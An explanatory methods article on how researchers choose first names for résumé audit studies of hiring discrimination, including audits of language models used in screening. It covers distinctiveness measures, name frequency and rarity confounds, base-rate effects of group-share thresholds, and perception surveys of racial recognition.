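# How to choose first names for résumé audit studies: distinctiveness, corpus frequency and frequency-matched controls

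## Why the choice of names decides what a résumé audit measures

A résumé audit study, or correspondence study, is an experiment on hiring. Researchers send employers fictitious job applications that are identical except for a cue such as the applicant's name, then compare the responses. Social scientists use the method to look for discrimination by race, ethnicity and gender because ordinary employment statistics cannot establish whether it occurs. Employers see things about applicants that survey data leave out, so two workers who look alike in the data may look different to the person hiring. In recent years researchers have also run the experiment on language models, which some employers now use to sort applications.

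Most résumé audits use the applicant's name to signal a group, such as a race. Employers who receive the same résumé under different names should infer that Lakisha Washington is a Black woman and Emily Walsh is a White woman. Researchers then attribute any difference in treatment to race. But the names also differ in other ways, and how much they differ depends on which names the researchers choose.

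### The Boston and Chicago experiment

Both names come from the study that set the pattern for most later ones. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper ads in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. To make the résumés realistic, they adapted real ones that job seekers had posted online, removing the names and contact details and replacing Boston schools and employers with Chicago ones and vice versa.

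For most ads, the researchers chose four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly assigned an African-American-sounding name to one résumé and a White-sounding name to the other. They took the first names from Massachusetts birth certificates, looking for names much more frequent in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago which race they associated with each name, and dropped the few names that people did not place as expected. Employers' calls went to voice mailboxes.

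Bertrand and Mullainathan found that résumés with White names drew callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for résumés with African-American names. Applicants with White names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while applicants with African-American names had to send about 15. They estimated that a White name increased callbacks as much as eight additional years of work experience. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) later found a smaller gap in the same direction in a much larger experiment. They sent more than 83,000 applications, and distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, according to the review of the field in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026).

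### What random assignment proves

Names were assigned to résumés at random, so the two sets of applicants were equally qualified on average. Those with White names had 7.86 years of experience and those with African-American names had 7.83, and 72 percent of each had a college degree. Earlier audits sent pairs of trained actors to interviews and could not guarantee this balance, because the actors differed in many small ways. The actors also knew the purpose of the study. Using résumés instead of actors avoids both problems, so the name must have caused the gap.

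Randomly assigning names to résumés can show that a name affects callbacks, but not which property of the name causes the effect. A researcher can assign "Lakisha" to a résumé at random, but cannot separate race from everything else the name brings to mind. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that, strictly, they measured the effect of how racial a name sounds, and that their results may not represent the average African-American, who may not have such a distinctive name.

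To attribute a name's effect to race, a researcher must assume excludability, which means that the name affects the response only through the group it signals. Butler and Homola (2017), in *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names*, point out that a name may signal other things without violating this assumption, as long as readers do not act on them. Excludability therefore holds if the names on the two lists differ only in the race they signal, or if readers are indifferent to any other differences.

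### What else a name conveys

Gender is the easiest of these properties to handle, since most first names indicate it and a researcher can compare women's names only with other women's names. Class is harder because an employer who reads "Latoya" may assume a poorer upbringing and react to that.

Butler and Homola tested for a reaction of this kind in an earlier audit of American state legislators, who had received 6,951 emails from 123 invented constituents. For each first name, they looked up the income, education, home value, voting record and party of real voters with that name. If legislators were responding to class or politics, Black names with richer bearers, for example, should have received more replies than other Black names. None of the 15 correlations they computed within racial groups was statistically distinguishable from zero, and their typical size was about 0.1. However,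 with only 26 to 46 names in each group, the test could have missed a moderate effect, and what holds for legislators answering email may not hold for employers.

An objection to the method is that what readers believe about a name's bearers can differ from the facts. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, studied these beliefs in five surveys with 11,530 respondents. Respondents guessed that people with typically Black names had less education and lower incomes than people with White or Asian names, and put Hispanic names lower still. Even when the researchers stated the person's degree, as a résumé does, respondents placed Black names in a lower social class than White ones, although a degree from an Ivy League university narrowed the difference considerably. These results show that names signal class but not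 that employers act on the signal, so the two findings are compatible.

People also infer age from first names. Johfre (2020), in *What Age Is in a Name?*, collected impressions of 228 first names from 830 people, who imagined the average Cayden as 16 and the average Deloris as about 66. Her list included all 36 first names from the Boston and Chicago experiment, and her participants took the Black names to be significantly younger than the White ones. Part of the callback gap could therefore be a penalty for seeming young. That part is probably small because, as Johfre acknowledges, a résumé's work history is a better indicator of age than a first name. But the problem is hard to design around, since Leroy was the only name she tested that people perceived as both clearly Black and over 40.

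Whether a name seems foreign also affects callbacks. In *Indiscriminate Discrimination*, Jacquemet and Yannelis (2012) sent identical résumés to Chicago employers under Anglo-Saxon names, African-American names, and invented foreign names whose origin most Americans could not identify. The Anglo-Saxon names drew nearly a third more callbacks than either of the other groups. They conclude that employers favor their own group over all outsiders. The result could also reflect a penalty on unfamiliar names, since employers are unlikely to have seen an invented name before.

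Names that signal the same race and gender are not interchangeable. In *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, Elder and Hayes (2023) gathered ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics and found wide variation within each race and gender. Two researchers who choose different Black women's names may therefore in effect be running different experiments.

### Rarity as a rival explanation

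Unfamiliarity deserves more attention than the rest because the usual way of choosing names tends to introduce it. Researchers want names that almost nobody outside one group has, and when that group is a minority, such names tend to have few bearers overall. In a city with 800,000 White and 200,000 Black residents, a name held by one in every thousand White residents and nobody else has 800 bearers. A name equally common among Black residents, and held by nobody else, has only 200. A stranger is therefore four times as likely to have met someone with the distinctively White name.

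Bertrand and Mullainathan considered whether their African-American names simply looked odd to personnel managers. They replied that the names are quite common among African-Americans, and that within each group they saw no systematic tendency for more frequent names to get more callbacks. The first point is weaker than it looks, because a name can be common among African-Americans and still be new to a manager who knows few African-Americans.

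Employers may mark down applicants with odd names because people mistake ease of reading for a good sign. Newman, Sanson and colleagues (2014), in *People with Easier to Pronounce Names Promote Truthiness of Claims*, showed students 18 foreign names, half easy to pronounce and half difficult, with both kinds drawn from the same regions of the world. The students rated the easy names as more familiar, less risky and less dangerous, and were a little more inclined to believe a piece of trivia when it came from someone with an easy name. The differences were modest (on a five-point scale of danger, easy names scored 2.46 and difficult ones 2.70), the ratings came from groups of 28 to 61 students, and the experiment varied pronunciation, not rarity. The results make a penalty on odd names plausible but don't show that employers apply one.

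The mechanism would be different with a language model. Employers have adopted models in hiring largely because of the volume of applications. According to The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026), firms now receive more applications than their staff can handle in the traditional way, and AI filters reject the vast majority. An employer's software gives the model the job posting, the résumé and an instruction, such as to answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview, and acts on the answer. The model's associations come largely from its training text, an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing from which it learns to predict what comes next. Its developers then adjust its behavior with further training.

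A model may form a less stable representation of a name that occurs a few hundred times in its training text than of one that occurs millions of times. Its responses to the rarer name may then be erratic or reflect the few contexts in which the name appeared. This is a hypothesis, and some evidence suggests that the handicap is limited. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compares how well language models and an established statistical method infer a person's race. The models' advantage was larger for common surnames, but it held for rare ones as well. So a model can often tell which group a rare surname belongs to, but this doesn't show whether it judges the bearer of a rare first name in the same way as the bearer of a common one.

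A penalty on rare names can easily pass for racial bias. Suppose a researcher sends out 1,000 résumés with White names and 1,000 with Black names. Common names appear on 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. One reader, human or machine, ignores race but calls back 10 percent of applicants with common names and 7 percent of those with rare names. Another reader ignores rarity but calls back 9.4 percent of White applicants and 7.6 percent of Black ones. Both readers call back 94 White applicants and 76 Black ones, so these totals can't show whether a reader responded to race or to rarity.

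| Callback rate | Reader who penalizes rare names | Reader who penalizes Black names |
|---|---|---|
| White, common name | 10% | 9.4% |
| White, rare name | 7% | 9.4% |
| Black, common name | 10% | 7.6% |
| Black, rare name | 7% | 7.6% |
| **All White names** | **9.4%** | **9.4%** |
| **All Black names** | **7.6%** | **7.6%** |

The totals are identical, so a researcher who reports only the totals will find a gap of 1.8 percentage points in both cases and may call both gaps racial discrimination. To tell the readers apart, the researcher has to compare names that are about equally common.

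The same reasoning fits in a line of algebra. Let the gap be the callback rate for Black names minus the rate for White names, in percentage points. Then

gap = b + c × d

where b is the effect of the racial signal, c is the effect of a name's being rare, and d is the share of rare names on the Black list minus the share on the White list. For the reader who penalizes rare names, b is 0, c is −3 and d is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which gives −1.8. As far as rarity is concerned, excludability holds if either c or d is zero. The researcher has no power over c, which depends on the reader. But d depends only on the list of names.

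A penalty on rare names can hide a racial preference as well as imitate one. If b were +1.8, so that the reader favored Black applicants, and c and d stayed as they were, the gap would be zero and the reader would look impartial. This matters for recent audits of language models such as *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), which tested 14 models with names from the lists of Bertrand and Mullainathan and of Kline, Rose and Walters. The oldest model, from 2023, favored White names by 2.12 points, while the newer ones showed either no significant gap or a preference for Black names of up to 3.01 points. If the Black names were the rarer ones, a penalty on rare names could not have produced that preference, but it could have made the preference look smaller than it is or accounted for some of the results near zero.

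A longer list of names doesn't remove the problem either. Keita and colleagues, who also audited language models, gave each combination of race and gender its own pool of between 670 and 1,452 different full names, because with only a handful a researcher cannot tell whether an effect comes from the group or from those particular names. Large pools average out the quirks of individual names, but if the names in one pool are rarer on the whole, that difference remains however many names are added.

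### Three questions for the designer

Researchers choosing names for an audit need to know how distinctive each name is, meaning how clearly it signals the group. They can measure this from population records, which show who has the name, or from surveys, which show which group people associate with it. The two measures sometimes disagree. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that Maurice and Jerome were distinctively African-American in birth records, but many people did not perceive them that way.

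The designer also has to find out how common the name is. For a human reader, the relevant measure is something like prevalence, the number of people who have the name, while for a language model it is closer to corpus frequency, the number of times the string of letters occurs in the training text. The two can differ greatly. Precious, one of the names that Johfre tested, is also an everyday adjective, so training text contains the word far more often than it mentions anyone called Precious.

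Some researchers set only a minimum frequency when choosing comparison names. For example, *Bias in the Tails* (2026), an audit of the candidate summaries that language models write, uses 320 first names, each above a minimum frequency and with at least a 90 percent probability of belonging to its group. A minimum excludes the rarest names, but one group's names may still be far more common than the other's. A stricter designer picks comparison names that are as frequent as the names under study, which brings d close to zero.

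Whether to match names on frequency depends on the purpose of the study. A designer who wants to learn whether readers respond to race itself should match them, because a difference in rarity would confound the result. But if the study is meant to measure how Black applicants actually fare, and their names really are rarer, matching would leave out any penalty on rare names, which is part of what those applicants face.

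## Population records: how strongly a name belongs to a group

To find names strongly associated with one group, researchers count how many people in each group have each name. They need records that give both first name and race. In the United States, these include birth certificates, voter files, mortgage applications and, since April 2026, census tables. Each source covers a different population, so a name can look overwhelmingly Black in one and only moderately Black in another.

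### Where the counts come from

Birth certificates are the traditional source. Bertrand and Mullainathan used those of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979, who were in their twenties by the time of the experiment, about the right age for the jobs. The birth years matter because naming fashions can change fast. *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names* (Fryer and Levitt, 2003) covers more than 16 million births in California from 1961 to 2000. In the 1960s, Black and White parents there chose fairly similar names. Within about seven years in the early 1970s, the name given to the median Black girl in segregated areas went from being twice as common among Black babies as among White babies to more than twenty times as common.

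Tzioumis (2018) decided against using birth certificates in *Demographic aspects of first names*. The certificates leave out immigrants, who made up about 13 percent of the population at the time. Many states also share birth records only with health authorities, and others publish totals that omit rare names.

The Social Security Administration publishes newborns' names for every year back to the 1800s. Its counts give sex but not race, so they help a designer with gender and age only. A single year of newborns is also a poor guide to adults' names. The U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026) finds little overlap between the names popular among babies born in 2020 and those popular in the whole population that year.

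*Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* (Rosenman, Olivella and Imai, 2023) combines the voter files of six Southern states that record voters' race at registration (Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, North Carolina and South Carolina) into a dictionary of about 136,000 first names. It covers only registered voters, of whom 62.8 percent are White and 21.8 percent Black. Its counts overstate the number of people because it combines seven snapshots of each state's file, taken between 2018 and 2021, and counts anyone who stayed on the rolls throughout seven times. The dictionary includes every name that appears at least 25 times, but 25 appearances may represent only four people. Almost 43 percent of its first names appear fewer than 50 times.

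Tzioumis used mortgage applications from 2007 and 2010, which came from across the country but were not representative of its population. Rosenman and colleagues calculated that 82.3 percent of the applicants were White and 4.2 percent were Black. Of the 91,526 different first names in the applications, Tzioumis kept only 4,250, generally those with at least 30 applicants. He also kept names with 15 to 29 applicants if they all belonged to one group, because even with 15 applicants the lower confidence limit for the group's share is 0.82. This is strong evidence that a name like Takashi, whose 17 bearers were all Asian, belongs to its group, since only about 6 percent of applicants were Asian. It is weak evidence for a name with 15 bearers who were all White, because about 82 percent of all applicants were White.

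The newest source is the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census*, which lists 53,615 first names with 100 or more bearers. It includes immigrants and people of all ages, and it comes from the census itself, whereas the only earlier list, from 1990, came from a follow-up survey, according to the Bureau's *First Name Data From the 2020 Census*. The tables do not separate names by age, so a designer who wants names typical of 30-year-olds still needs birth records. The Bureau also alters the counts slightly to protect privacy. Some counts in the version for researchers are negative, so the smallest ones are unreliable.

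The census list omits first names with fewer than 100 bearers, which affects Black names far more than White ones. Dasanaike and Imai (2026) report in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* that the list covers 91 percent of the population. But they also compared it with the records of two million voters in North Carolina and Florida, and their figures imply that about 14 percent of the Black voters had a first name that is not on the list, against less than 2 percent of the White voters. A designer who works from the list will therefore miss many of the names that Black Americans have.

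### Three measures of distinctiveness

Suppose that 40 of every 10,000 Black babies and 2 of every 10,000 White babies have a certain name. The likelihood ratio is the Black share divided by the White share, so it is 20 for this name. For a White name, the ratio is the White share divided by the Black share.

Fryer and Levitt put the same two shares on a scale from 0 to 100, which they call the Black Name Index:

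index = 100 × P(name | Black) / [P(name | Black) + P(name | White)]

P(name | Black) is the share of Black babies who have the name. In the example the index is 100 × 40/42, or about 95. A name equally common in both groups scores 50, and one that only Black babies have scores 100. The index equals 100 × LR/(LR + 1), where LR is the likelihood ratio, so the two measures contain the same information. Neither depends on how many Black and White people there are, or on how popular the name is overall.

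The group share is the probability that someone with the name belongs to the group, and it does depend on the groups' sizes. If there are as many Black babies as White ones, 40 of every 42 babies with the name are Black, which is 95 percent and matches the index. If there are five White babies for every Black one, there are 10 White bearers for every 40 Black ones, and the group share drops to 80 percent even though parents in both groups choose the name exactly as often as before. In general, with two groups,

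group share / (1 − group share) = likelihood ratio × (size of the group / size of the other group)

The next table applies this to three names for which Bertrand and Mullainathan calculated likelihood ratios. It shows the group shares that each ratio would imply in three populations. The shares count only Black and White people and assume that each group uses the name as often everywhere as it did in Massachusetts. The first population is 75.5 percent White and 13.6 percent Black, roughly the US proportions when Hispanic people count toward whichever race they report.

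| Name | Likelihood ratio | Black Name Index | Group share, 75.5% White and 13.6% Black | Group share, Southern voters | Group share, mortgage applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamika | 284 | 99.6 | 98% | 99% | 94% |
| Jamal | 257 | 99.6 | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| Leroy | 44.5 | 97.8 | 89% | 94% | 69% |

Leroy would pass a threshold of 0.9 among Southern voters, fall just below it in the first population and fall far below it among mortgage applicants. The table also shows a weakness of the index, which gives very distinctive names similar scores. Tamika's likelihood ratio is more than six times Leroy's, but their index scores differ by less than two points.

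A ratio calculated in one place may not hold in another. Rosenman and colleagues checked this for surnames by comparing their voter files with the 2010 census. The share of each group with a given surname was similar in the two sources, except among Asian Americans. Nguyen and Patel were more common among Asian voters in the South than among Asian Americans nationally, because people of Vietnamese and Indian origin make up a larger share of the South's Asian population. The researchers could not test first names this way because the census had not yet published first names by race.

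### Why one threshold gives unequal lists

Many designers choose names by group share and apply one threshold to every group. This looks fair, but it sets very different standards.

In a population that is 75.5 percent White and 13.6 percent Black, there are 75.5/13.6 = 5.55 White people for every Black person. If only these two groups are counted, a group share of 0.9 means that a name has nine bearers inside the group for every one outside it. Because White people outnumber Black people, a Black name reaches that share only if its likelihood ratio is at least 9 × 5.55, or about 50, meaning that it is about 50 times as common among Black people as among White people. A White name needs a ratio of only 9/5.55, or about 1.6. The White list can therefore include names that are much less distinctive than any on the Black list.

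| Population | White | Black | Ratio needed for a Black name | Ratio needed for a White name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 75.5% | 13.6% | 50 | 1.6 |
| 2020 census, Hispanic people counted separately | 57.8% | 12.1% | 43 | 1.9 |
| Southern voter files | 62.8% | 21.8% | 26 | 3.1 |
| Mortgage applicants | 82.3% | 4.2% | 176 | 0.46 |

White applicants outnumber Black applicants by almost 20 to 1 in the mortgage data, so the ratio needed for a White name is below 1. A name could be held by twice as large a share of Black applicants as of White applicants and still count as 90 percent White. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues, 2022) lists Doris as 76.7 percent White and 13.5 percent Black among mortgage applicants, yet Black applicants were about three and a half times as likely as White applicants to have that name.

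Black names look less distinctive in mortgage data partly because few of the applicants are Black. Tzioumis concluded that first names do not distinguish Black applicants well, since most of those in a test sample had names with a Black group share below 20 percent. But in the mortgage data, a name with a 20 percent share is already about five times as common among Black applicants as among White ones.

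Kozlowski and colleagues tried to infer the race of American scientists from their names, and found that thresholds undercount Black authors and overcount White ones. One of their remedies was to reweight the mortgage data. They multiplied each group's count for every name by the ratio of the group's size in the census to its size in the mortgage data, then recalculated the shares. With their figures, this lowers Doris's White share from 77 percent to 52 percent and raises its Black share from 13.5 percent to 33 percent.

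Reweighting corrects for an unrepresentative source, but the inequality remains because White people also outnumber Black people in the census. To remove it, the designer has to set the threshold on the likelihood ratio or the index. Rosenman and colleagues publish the share of each group with each name alongside the group shares, so the designer can calculate the likelihood ratio by dividing one column by another.

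A single threshold on group share makes a reader equally sure of race for both lists if the reader assumes that applicants have the same racial makeup as the population. That reader would be 90 percent sure of the applicant's race in both cases, but most of the confidence in the White name comes from the population, since the reader would be 85 percent sure that the applicant was White without seeing a name. If half the applicants for a job are Black, the barely White name leaves the reader only 62 percent sure, while the Black name leaves the reader 98 percent sure. Employers differ in who applies to them, and nobody knows what proportions are implicit in a language model's responses, so names with high likelihood ratios on both lists are safer.

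Small counts also favor White names. Suppose a name is equally popular in both groups and 30 people in the records have it. In the example population, it has a 31 percent probability of appearing at least 90 percent White by chance, but almost no probability of appearing 90 percent Black. With 200 people, the probability of wrongly classifying the name as White drops to about 2 percent. A minimum count therefore prevents more errors in the White list than in the Black list.

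### Infinite ratios in the Boston and Chicago list

Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided the base-rate problem by choosing names by likelihood ratio, but they had difficulty with small counts. Only seven of the 36 first names they used have a finite ratio. Besides Tamika, Jamal and Leroy, these are Aisha (209), Keisha (116), Jermaine (90.5) and Tyrone (62.5). Nearly all the others, including every White name, have an infinite ratio.

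The Massachusetts data omit any count below five, so a name with four White babies looks the same as a name with none. Bertrand and Mullainathan treated the missing counts as zero, and dividing by zero gives an infinite ratio even if as many as four babies in the other group had the name. They noted that this mainly affects the count of African-American babies with White names.

An invented example shows how much a hidden count matters. Suppose the records cover 10,000 Black girls and 200,000 White girls, and the smaller count is hidden for each of three names. Each hidden count could be anything from zero to four. A count of four gives the lowest possible ratio. If the count is zero, the designer can still get a finite ratio by smoothing, which means adding a small constant, often 0.5, to every count before dividing.

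| Name | Black girls | White girls | Ratio as published | Ratio if the hidden count is 4 | Smoothed ratio if the hidden count is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black name, fairly common | 40 | hidden | infinite | 200 | 1,620 |
| Black name, rare | 6 | hidden | infinite | 30 | 260 |
| White name | hidden | 400 | infinite | 5 | 40 |

For the first name, the smoothed ratio is (40.5/10,000) / (0.5/200,000) = 1,620. The published ratios rank the two Black names as equal, but smoothing gives a higher ratio to the one with more evidence behind it. The White name is much less strongly tied to its group than either label suggests. Four girls are a far larger share of 10,000 than of 200,000, so an "infinite" White name may be only five times as common among White girls as among Black girls.

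The smoothed figures are useful for ranking names, but they shouldn't be taken too literally because they depend on the constant. Adding 1 instead of 0.5 would roughly halve the first ratio. A careful designer would also report the lowest possible ratio, because if that is high enough, the hidden count doesn't matter.

Ranking names by unsmoothed ratios also pushes rare names toward the top. The fewer people have a name, the more likely the other group's count is to fall below five by chance, which makes the ratio infinite. A popular name gets an infinite ratio only if almost everyone who has it belongs to one group.

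### What a strict rule leaves

Stricter rules leave fewer names, and some groups run out of names before others. For *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, an audit of language models, Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024) wanted 40 first names for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, 320 in all. They started with Rosenman and colleagues' dictionary, dropped names with fewer than 200 appearances, and picked at random from those with a group share of at least 0.9. (The main text gives the threshold as 0.8, but the appendix, which details the procedure, gives 0.9.) Because the dictionary counts many voters seven times, 200 appearances can mean as few as 29 people.

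The rule produced enough White and Black names but too few for Hispanic men, Asian men and Asian women, because a name needs a higher likelihood ratio to reach the same group share when the group's base rate is lower. With more than two groups, the ratio can compare one group with everyone else. Among the Southern voters, a group share of 0.9 then requires a ratio of about 5 for a White name, 31 for a Black name, 100 for a Hispanic name and 530 for an Asian name, since Asian people are less than 2 percent of those voters.

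Nghiem and colleagues filled the gaps from Tzioumis's mortgage list, taking 10 of the 40 Hispanic men's names and half of the Asian names from it. For the Asian names, they lowered the threshold to 0.8 but required each name to be among the most frequent quarter of the list. Asian people are a larger share of mortgage applicants than of Southern voters, so a name from this list needed a ratio of only about 60. The Asian lists therefore combine names from two sources whose required ratios differ by a factor of nine.

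The lists also reflect the region. About four in five Hispanic voters in the six states live in Florida, and the Hispanic names include Maikel, Yunior and Niurka, which are typical of Cuban families and much less so of Mexican ones. Roughly half of the Asian men's names are Vietnamese. A threshold on group share does not balance names by national origin, so a designer who wants to know how readers treat Hispanic or Asian applicants in general would need to do that separately.

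For Black names, the main drawback of a strict cutoff is that the names that pass it tend to be rare. More than 40 percent of the Black girls born in California in the years before Fryer and Levitt's study had a name that none of the roughly 100,000 White girls born in the same year received. These names are perfectly distinctive, but many are too rare to use in an audit. Nearly 30 percent of Black girls had a name that no other child born in the state that year shared, compared with about 5 percent of White girls. The median Black child shared a first name with 23 others born that year, and the median White child with 351.

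A minimum count like the one Nghiem and colleagues used removes one-of-a-kind names but does not make the two lists equally common. In the Boston and Chicago experiment, the nine Black women's names belonged to 7.1 percent of Black girls born in Massachusetts, and the nine White women's names to 3.8 percent of White girls. For men, the figures were 3.1 percent for the Black names and 1.7 percent for the White names. In a population with 5.55 White people for every Black person, these percentages would mean that about three times as many people had the White names as the Black names.

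If the designer loosens the rule and accepts Black names with a likelihood ratio of 5, more of the names will be common, and they will resemble the names most Black Americans have. But many readers will not recognize the applicant as Black, and the measured gap will shrink for that reason alone. The designer cannot choose a cutoff from records alone, because a name can be distinctive in the records without being widely recognized. Neil had an infinite ratio in Massachusetts, but only 65 percent of the people Bertrand and Mullainathan asked took it for a White name.

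### Gender shares

The same measures work for gender, where base rates matter little because there are about as many women as men. With equal numbers, a woman's or man's name needs a likelihood ratio of 9 to reach a group share of 0.9. An unbalanced source changes this only slightly. Women are 53.7 percent of the Southern voters and, by Rosenman and colleagues' estimate, 44.2 percent of the mortgage applicants, so a woman's name would need a ratio of about 8 among the voters and 11 among the applicants.

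According to the U.S. Census Bureau, most first names belong to one sex at least 95 percent of the time, a ratio of 19 to 1 or more. The exceptions include Harley, Emerson and Quinn, which the Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) describes as close to evenly split. Nghiem and colleagues assigned gender from the Social Security counts with a threshold of 0.5, which puts a name on the women's list even if only 51 percent of the people who have it are female. A threshold of 0.95 would exclude the ambiguous names and still leave most of the others. It would be harder to apply to names rarely given to American-born babies, since the Social Security counts for them are small.

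A designer who needs names for Black women should also check race and sex together. Birth certificates allow this because they record both for each child. The census publishes separate tables of first names by race and by sex, so a designer can't tell from them whether a name is mostly female in one racial group and mostly male in another.

Rarity is a problem in gender audits too, because parents choose from a wider range of names for girls. The ten most common men's names cover 16 percent of American men, while the top ten women's names cover just under 8 percent of women. If a designer takes the top ten for each sex, the men's names will have about twice as many bearers as the women's.

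## Perception surveys: what readers and models take a name to mean

Employers judge a name by the people they have met or heard of who have it, rather than by birth records, so researchers need surveys to find out what race a name suggests to people. The recognition rate is the share of respondents who associate a name with the race the researcher intended.

Bertrand and Mullainathan checked their names by asking thirty people to classify each one as White, African American, other or cannot tell. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which failed the check. With so few respondents, the check could detect only bad failures. If 27 of 30 people link a name to the intended race, the rate among people in general could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 97 percent. The threshold for keeping a name was also low, since the researchers kept Brendan, which a third of respondents did not identify as White.

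Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found 89 audits since 1970 that used names to signal race. Researchers tested the names on people first in only 17.5 percent of these audits. In 37.5 percent, they reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or from a list in the book *Freakonomics*.

### Which Black names people recognize

Gaddis ran a much larger test. He picked 80 Black, 80 White and 40 Hispanic first names from records of births in New York State from 1994 to 2012, which show the race and education of the mothers who chose each name. With two exceptions, he counted a name as Black if more than half of the babies who received it had Black mothers.

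In 2014 and 2015, Gaddis showed 20 of the names to each of 7,881 people on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks, and asked them to type the race they associated with each name, or "none." Gaddis randomly assigned some respondents to see first names alone and others to see them with surnames typical of one group.

| Respondents saw the first name with | Black first names recognized as Black | White first names recognized as White |
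|---|---|---|
| No surname | 75.0% | 87.3% |
| A surname typical of the same group | 82.5% | 92.4% |
| A White surname (Black first names) or a Black surname (White first names) | 66.5% | 67.9% |

A Black surname helps signal race, but only nine of the 1,000 most common surnames in the 2000 census belong mostly to Black people. Of the surnames Gaddis used, Washington is the most distinctively Black, at 89.9 percent, while only 53 percent of people named Jackson are Black.

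Recognition rates for individual first names varied far more than these averages suggest. With a Black surname, more than 95 percent of respondents recognized DaShawn, Tanisha, Tremayne, Jamal and DaQuan as Black, but fewer than 65 percent recognized Bria, Sade, Kaylah, Lyric or Jasmine. Jasmine's low rate is unsurprising because only a third of New York's Jasmines had Black mothers. Jacquemet and Yannelis had nevertheless used it as an African-American name in their audit.

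Much of the variation is related to the education of the mothers who choose the names. Gaddis divided the Black names into four groups by the share of mothers who had attended college. Respondents recognized the names as Black 91.8 percent of the time in the group with the least educated mothers and 59.5 percent of the time in the group with the most educated mothers. DaShawn and Tanisha are typical of the names that less educated Black mothers choose, while Jalen and Nia are typical of those that more educated Black mothers choose.

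Differences in group share do not explain this pattern. About 92 percent of the babies with either name, DaQuan or Jabari, had Black mothers, but only 12.8 percent of the mothers who chose DaQuan had attended college, compared with 56.8 percent of those who chose Jabari. Gaddis used a regression to separate the influence of group share from that of mothers' education. He estimated that the odds of recognition (the number of people who recognize a name for each person who does not) are about 6.6 times as high for names with the least educated mothers as for names with the most educated ones. The odds only about double between a name whose mothers are half Black and one whose mothers are all Black. Choosing names with an ever higher group share therefore does little to improve recognition.

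Popularity made even less difference. Among Black names with similar group shares and similarly educated mothers, doubling the number of babies with the name lowered the odds of recognition by only about 3 percent. Designers who want to avoid rare names can therefore use more common Black names, which need not be much harder to recognize.

Recognition also depends on the reader. Black respondents recognized 79.6 percent of the Black names, White respondents 75.1 percent and Asian respondents 67.7 percent. Mechanical Turk workers are younger and more educated than Americans in general, and hiring managers may recognize more or fewer names than these workers do.

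### How weak recognition shrinks the measured gap

Employers cannot discriminate against an applicant for being Black if they do not realize that the applicant is Black. The earlier equation for the callback gap, gap = b + c × d, left this out. If only a share r of readers recognizes the Black names, the equation becomes

gap = r × b + c × d

where b is now the effect of race on readers who recognize it, and c × d is still the part of the gap that comes from rarity. The equation assumes that all other readers treat the applicant as White, and that nobody takes the White names for Black ones.

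If b is −2 points and rarity contributes −0.6, the gap is −2.4 points with names that 91.8 percent of readers recognize, and a quarter of it is due to rarity. The gap shrinks to −1.8 points when 59.5 percent recognize the names, and rarity then accounts for a third of it. Poorly recognized names therefore make discrimination look smaller and make rarity a more serious rival explanation.

A well-known audit by Rajeev Darolia and colleagues may have had this problem. It found no racial discrimination, and some media coverage treated the result as a sign of progress. *Study suggests researchers look more closely at connections between names and race* (Wolf, 2017) reports that the applicants meant to be seen as Black had the first names Chloe and Ryan, and that only their surnames, Washington and Jefferson, signaled race. The researchers had chosen ordinary first names to avoid signaling class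 as well. Gaddis told Wolf that he understood the aim but doubted that two such names could support a strong conclusion about discrimination.

His own survey supports his doubt. When he paired White first names, including Chloe and Ryan, with a Black surname, respondents still read them as White 67.9 percent of the time, so r was at most about 0.32. If recognizing an applicant as Black lowered callbacks by 3.2 points, the gap that Bertrand and Mullainathan found, names like these would produce a gap of at most about 1 point.

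Even a large audit could miss a gap that small. The race comparison comes from *Do Employers Prefer Workers Who Attend For-Profit Colleges?*, for which Darolia, Koedel and colleagues (2014) sent almost 9,000 résumés to job postings in seven cities. If the résumés were split evenly between the two kinds of name and 10 percent drew a callback, only a gap of about 1.2 points or more would be statistically significant. Two other teams studied for-profit credentials around the same time, in many of the same cities but with different names, and the three audits disagreed about racial discrimination. Gaddis suspects that the names were partly responsible, though he notes the studies differed in other ways.

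The null result may still be accurate for applicants with names like Chloe Washington, and such applicants are common. Only 18.9 percent of Black children born in New York during the period Gaddis studied had a first name that Black mothers chose more often than White mothers did. If employers do not recognize the rest as Black from their résumés, those applicants may escape discrimination until the interview. But an audit with such names cannot show how employers treat applicants they know to be Black.

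### Databases of rated names and the rating gap

Designers can now look up ratings instead of testing every name themselves. Elder and Hayes published ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 surnames, and also rated 336 first names on 26 characteristics. They repeated an experiment by Christopher DeSante to show that the choice of names matters.

Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, tested full names, which is what an employer sees. For each of four racial groups, they combined ten first names with ten surnames. They added 200 names that pair an English first name with an Asian surname, for a total of 600. In three surveys in 2021, 4,026 people guessed race, education, income and citizenship from these names. Each name has about 74 evaluations.

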